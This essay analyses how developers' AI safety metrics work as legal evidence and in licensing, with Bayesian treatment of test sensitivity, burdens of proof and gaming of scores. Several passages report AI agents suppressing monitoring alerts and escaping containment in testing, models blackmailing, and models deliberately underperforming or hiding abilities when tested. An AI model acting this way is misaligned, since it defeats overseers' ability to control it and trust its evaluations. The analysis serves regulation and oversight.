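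The hearsay rule applies when a developer offers its own published figure to prove that its model was safe. The developer may be able to use the exception for routine business records, but a judge can exclude records prepared in an untrustworthy way. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a railway rely on an accident report by its own driver, because such reports were mainly useful for litigation, not for running trains. A log that engineers keep of every test is more likely to qualify for the exception than a post announcing the model's launch. The developer can also call the people who ran the test as witnesses, but the other side can then ask them about discarded runs and rejected versions.

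A company's own figure is weaker evidence for the company than against it because of the company's incentives, but a figure that now damages the company may once have helped it attract customers. If a developer inflated its coding score to win business, a plaintiff who uses that score to show danger benefits from the exaggeration. The rule makes the score admissible, but the jury must still decide how much to believe it.

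An expert will usually have to explain what a metric means. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) and Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the judge first decides whether the expert's method is reliable. The judge may ask whether other people can test it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether there are standards for carrying it out, and whether other experts accept it. METR's time horizon would do fairly well on these questions, since METR publishes its method and uncertainty ranges. It would be hard to estimate an error rate for a 99% block rate published without the number of attempts.

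The wording of Rule 702 became stricter in December 2023. The party calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including that the opinion reflects a reliable application of the method to the facts. A judge might let an expert testify that Fable 5's new classifier blocked one technique over 99% of the time, but exclude the opinion that it would stop 99% of attackers. California's state courts use their own tests, but they also admit an opponent's statements and exclude speculative expert opinions.

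### Developers' figures in current AI cases

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies heavily on OpenAI's own statements. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says the state also cites OpenAI's reports that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise.

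The state treats OpenAI's damaging statements as true and calls the reassuring ones "self-serving", an approach that closely follows the rules on hearsay. To turn the number 80 into a rate, the court would need the number of tests and a definition of losing control. If OpenAI had run 100,000 tests, the rate would be 0.08%. But the state may not need a rate, because even a few incidents before the attack could show that OpenAI knew its containment was failing. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, so the missing details may emerge only if the court orders their release.

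OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the safeguards it has strengthened since July. California law generally stops plaintiffs from using later improvements like these to prove earlier negligence, so that companies are not punished for making them.

In the same month, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe. These statements are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence of its size, because the 25% did not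 come from a test. The court may never reach that question, since this California law requires private plaintiffs, though not the attorney general, to show that they lost money or property.

In an earlier case, filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that its moderation system had flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI denied responsibility. If the allegation is right, the classifier's accuracy weakens OpenAI's position, because it suggests that the company had a warning and let the conversations continue. Florida has also sued OpenAI, asking a state court to treat the company's marketing and sale of ChatGPT as a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

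Developers sometimes praise their own models in court filings. In its antitrust complaint against Apple and OpenAI, xAI (2025) stated that its chatbot Grok had won only a few percent of the market "despite accolades about its superior features". xAI would need witnesses or independent tests to prove that Grok was better, because its own publicity would be hearsay.

All of these are allegations, and a judge who lets a case proceed has not found them true. Rulings on developers' technical evidence are harder to find. One came in May 2025, when music publishers suing Anthropic for copyright infringement wanted a sample of users' exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's data scientist filed a statement about how large the sample should be, and a federal magistrate judge struck out part of it because Claude had introduced the wrong title and authors into a citation. The judge ordered a sample of five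 million exchanges, but did not assess a benchmark score or a block rate.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a developer's metric can support a licensing decision, which is unsurprising because there is no licensing statute. If Congress passes a law like the MONITOR Act, the first developer refused approval will probably ask a court to decide the question.

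## How much weight a metric can bear in a decision

A regulator that may have to defend a refusal in court must be able to explain to a judge how it weighed the developer's figures. If a developer reports that its model failed a set of hacking tasks, the regulator still needs to estimate how likely it is that the model can hack. That depends on how often the test gives a wrong result and how likely the capability seemed before the test.

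### What a clean result is worth

A test's sensitivity is the chance that it detects a dangerous capability in a model that has one. Its specificity is the chance that it clears a model without one. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of models like the applicant's have the capability, and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

If 200 of 1,000 models had a dangerous capability, a test with 80% sensitivity would miss 40 of them. With 90% specificity, it would correctly clear 720 of the other 800. About 5% of the cleared models (40 of 760) would therefore have the capability. If weak elicitation or selective reporting cut the sensitivity to 40%, a clean result would look the same when published, but about 14% of the cleared models (120 of 840) would have the capability.

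If p is the chance of the capability before the test, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the chance after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c)

The answer depends heavily on p. If p were 50%, perhaps because the previous model almost had the capability, a clean result would leave an 18% chance that the new model has it with the stronger test and 40% with the weaker one. Officials and developers will often disagree about p, so it helps to keep p separate from the quality of the test. A clean result multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − s)/c, which is 0.22 for the stronger test and 0.67 for the weaker one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes that developers publish this kind of ratio with each clean result so that readers can apply it to their own estimate of p.

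A large loss of sensitivity is realistic. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Selective publication can cause a similar loss. If the stronger test's errors were independent from run to run, a developer that ran it four times and published a clean result if it got one would cut the sensitivity from 80% to 41%.

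Developers could measure sensitivity by running the test on positive controls, which are models already known to have the capability. Kaur writes that companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. A few controls would give only an imprecise estimate. If a test detected the capability in 8 out of 10, the 95% range for its sensitivity would be 44% to 97%, so after a clean result in the example, the probability that the model has the capability could be anywhere from under 1% to 13%. The measured sensitivity would also be too high if the applicant's model recognised tests and hid its ability while the controls did not.

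Specificity matters as well. If a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 85% of harmless ones, a clean result still leaves a 14% chance that the model has the capability. An official therefore needs a red team to report how often its test fails harmless models as well as how often it catches dangerous ones.

### Figures that hurt the publisher

The example can also show how much extra weight a figure deserves when it goes against its publisher's interest. Suppose a developer wants a clean result and changes the set-up to turn half of its bad results into clean ones. Even with the stronger test, the chance that a model with a clean report has the capability rises from 5% to 14%. A dangerous model is still eight times as likely as a harmless one to produce a published bad result, so the chance of the capability after a bad report stays at 67%.

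If all of a licence applicant's interests favour understating a problem, an official can treat what it admits as a minimum. An applicant that reports ten bypasses of its safeguard has probably found at least ten.

A bad result loses much of this extra weight when the developer also gains from looking dangerous, as it may with investors. If the developer turned a fifth of its clean results into bad ones and left its bad results unchanged, a bad report would mean a 43% chance that the model has the capability, instead of 67%. An official who can't tell which incentive was stronger should discount both kinds of result.

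A developer also has mixed interests when it publishes unfavourable results. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, written by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, reports that the group now tends to cite evidence such as Anthropic's own results on blackmail by its models, and rarely mentions the main evaluation organisations. This is sensible, because Anthropic published those results even though they could put customers off. But Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for candour, which makes its favourable figures more persuasive. An official can believe the blackmail results without trusting the company's block rates more.

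### The cost of each mistake

Whether a 5% chance of danger is low enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose wrongly approving a dangerous model does L times as much harm as wrongly refusing a harmless one. Approval then does less expected harm if the chance of danger is below 1/(L + 1). After a clean result, this means approval is better if L is below 18 for the stronger test, or below 6 for the weaker one. A regulator that thought wrongful approval ten times as harmful as wrongful refusal would therefore approve the model after a clean result from the stronger test but refuse it after one from the weaker test.

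L will usually be higher for a model that anyone can download. If L were 100, the chance of danger would have to be below 1% to justify licensing the model. Even two independent clean results from the stronger test would leave that chance at 1.2%.

Kaur calculates how large a safeguard test would have to be at this level of caution. The regulator starts out considering it equally likely that the safeguard fails at a given rate or at half that rate. To approve it, the regulator would need 915 prompts without a failure if the higher rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. These numbers assume independent prompts. If the prompts came in groups of 25 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the regulator would need roughly 3.4 times as many.

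Wrongful refusals are easier to overlook because some never appear in the regulator's files. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* includes among them good products whose makers never apply because they expect the trials to cost more than the product would earn, which can happen with drugs for rare diseases. A small AI developer could be in the same position. In the paper's model, an applicant that knows its product is poor runs the smallest trial allowed, since a larger one would be more likely to expose it, so the regulator should set a minimum test size.

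### The same figure under two burdens of proof

Suppose one law requires the developer to show that the chance of a dangerous capability is below 10%, and another requires the government to show that it is above 50%.

| Evidence in the example | Chance of the capability | If the developer has the burden | If the government has the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | Refuse | Release |
| Clean result, weaker test | 14% | Refuse | Release |
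| Clean result, stronger test | 5% | Release | Release |
| Bad result, stronger test | 67% | Refuse | Refuse |

If the government must prove that a model is dangerous, a test can only hurt the developer, because it could release the model without one. The developer therefore has a reason not to look for danger. If the developer must prove that the model is safe, it needs a convincing test that finds no danger, so it has a reason to pay for good elicitation and let others check it.

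*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that outside evaluations put the burden of proof on the public, because companies can carry on until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous. The author wants companies to prove that their research won't cause human extinction. One commenter replied that the public already bears this burden unless a law says otherwise, and that any adequate regulation will include evaluations. The commenter is right that evaluators didn't create the problem, since a legislature could use the same tests under either rule. But the author's complaint fairly describes voluntary testing, where a company loses nothing if the evidence is weak.

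METR agreed with the conclusion of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report but found its evidence inadequate, which shows how much can depend on who has the burden of proof. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, Claude Opus 4.6 had maxed out the tests that had ruled out the relevant capability in earlier models, so Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers. A developer with the burden of proof would have to try to quantify the sensitivity of such a survey, which would be hard.

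### What each use requires

The conditions for relying on a developer's figure vary with how the official uses it.

| Use | Independent verification | Stable definition | Allowance for incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scrutiny | Unnecessary | A rough measure is enough | Accept a high capability score, but don't let a low one cancel another trigger |
| Exempt | Necessary, including a check of the elicitation | Model version, tasks and threshold fixed before the test | Assume the score is too low unless the regulator can rule out selection |
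| Approve | Necessary for both capabilities and safeguards | As for exemption, with an expiry date | Discount favourable figures and prefer the regulator's own tests |
| Refuse | Can follow a temporary refusal | Clear enough to tell the applicant what to fix | An applicant's own admission may be enough |

A metric that only triggers further testing needs high sensitivity but can have poor specificity. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. It would catch 190 of the dangerous models and send 400 harmless ones for unnecessary tests. Of the 410 models it let through, 10, or about 2%, would be dangerous. If developers could reduce the sensitivity to 60% through weak elicitation, 80 of the 480 models let through would be dangerous, or about 17%. If the models that pass the screen face no other review, they are exempt in practice,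 and the stricter conditions for exemption should apply.

To approve a model, an official also needs a reason to think that the test resembles real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 queries from real users and found little similarity. Most users aren't attackers, though, so the tests could still resemble real attacks. There is apparently no large public collection of attackers' prompts to compare them with. A developer that wants approval based on a block rate would have to supply that comparison, perhaps from its own records of misuse.

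A single demonstration can justify a refusal if the model actually performs the dangerous task. But many tests use safer substitutes, which can produce false alarms. In the example, a third of the models that failed the stronger test would be harmless. A second failure on an independent test would raise the chance of the capability from 67% to 94%. This supports a temporary refusal after one failure and a lasting refusal only after a second. The Cato Institute argues that restrictions should come with public reasons and a chance to appeal, even under a vetting system created by Congress. An appeal would let the developer try to show that the test had produced a false alarm.

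### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two ways of deciding when a model is too dangerous. A capability threshold might restrict any model that passes 45% of a set of hacking tasks. A risk threshold limits the expected harm directly, for instance by capping how much a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that costs more than a set amount. British nuclear regulation uses risk thresholds. It treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

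Risk thresholds deal with the harm people care about and put different dangers in the same units, so a company is less likely to spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a worse one. But estimates of AI risk are much less reliable than test scores. If an estimate multiplies four quantities, each uncertain by a factor of three, the result is uncertain by a factor of about nine even if the errors are independent. That leaves an applicant plenty of room to choose low values, and Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds would encourage this.

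*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. This seems right for licensing, because the regulator could make the uncertain risk estimate once, in public, before it knew which applicants would benefit. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends that evaluators agree on thresholds while designing a test, so that they don't argue about them after seeing the results.

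A capability threshold alone doesn't account for safeguards. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each limit on a measure of risk with a required level of protection. A model that exceeded the limit for hacking could be released only if its safeguard achieved a stated block rate, and the developer would have to pause if the safeguard couldn't reach that rate.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a developer typically prepares one before a major decision by its board or a regulator. Because each metric supports one step in the argument, an official can see what else must be true for the conclusion to follow.

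An argument's conclusion can be doubtful even if every step looks strong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a safety case about cyber misuse that had seven components, all of which had to hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, the conclusion would have only about a 70% chance of being right.

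Separate arguments for the same conclusion can make it more reliable. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. For example, a developer might argue both that its model can't carry out a certain attack and that its safeguards would stop anyone who tried. But if the same team did the elicitation for both arguments, one mistake could undermine both.

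Safety engineers have used safety cases for decades, and some think AI developers have copied only part of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft makers also test their products, but they base their case for safety on engineering decisions made throughout development. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to justify a decision already made.

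A regulator could reduce that danger by asking for the argument early. Belfield suggests developers might have to submit one before a large training run. Barrett and colleagues also recommend bringing in outsiders to look for flaws in it.

### Doubts that any current metric is enough

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argue that tests can confirm that a model has an ability but can't rule one out. A model that fails a task might still succeed with better tools or further training, and nobody has a reliable way to tell when testers have brought out everything it can do.

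Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse if testers were better than attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. Testers might have that advantage if they could retrain the model and switch off its safeguards, but they would lose it if attackers could download or steal the model. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable solution for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because it could use abilities that testers never found or deliberately do badly on the tests.

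In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell raise a more moderate doubt. They study systems that make a product's approval depend on required experiments, and they find several reasons to think that a simple version would suit the most advanced AI models badly.

Kaur thinks critics have gone too far in dismissing clean results. If a safeguard fails 1 time in 100, a test of 520 prompts should produce about five failures. If the test produces none, the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. But the same result is little evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

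Kaur's calculation works well for fairly common failures if the tests resemble real use. It doesn't help much with the dangers that worry Barnett and Thiergart, which may be very rare or may come from a model that behaves differently when tested. For those, a regulator would need other evidence or protections, such as limits on who can use the model.

### When a licence depends on the number

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. A developer that needs a certain score to get a licence will work to reach it, whether or not this makes its model safer.

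Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why a decision-maker should give a score that can be gamed less weight than the data seem to justify. In their model, people put more effort into gaming a score when decisions depend on it more. In a simple case, developers vary equally in the quality of their safeguards and in their ability to inflate their scores. A regulator that took the scores at face value would then have the same average squared error as one that ignored them. If it kept adjusting the weight to fit the latest data, it would settle on about 68% of full weight and remove 68% of that error. If it committed in advance to about 59% of full weight, it would remove 71%.

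The improvement is small in this case, and it lasts only if the regulator keeps its commitment to give the scores less weight. Developers then game the scores less, so the scores become reliable enough to justify more weight than the rule gives them. Officials will be tempted to increase that weight, which would bring back the gaming.

Secret tests are another remedy. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics instead of checking only those the company selected. Secret tests need to be replaced regularly, because a developer can record the prompts if the test runs on its servers. The regulator could also use them to check a public score. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attacks in a public test but only 85% of fresh attacks of similar difficulty, the 85% is probably a better guide.

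Using several measures makes gaming harder as long as a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes separate gates so that high accuracy could not compensate for poor human control. Suppose a regulator used five independent gates, each as weak as the 40% test in the earlier example. Only 8% of dangerous models would pass all five, and about 3% of the models that passed would be dangerous. But 41% of harmless models would fail at least one gate. If the regulator let applicants retake each failed gate once, 5% of harmless models would still fail, but 42% of dangerous ones would pass.
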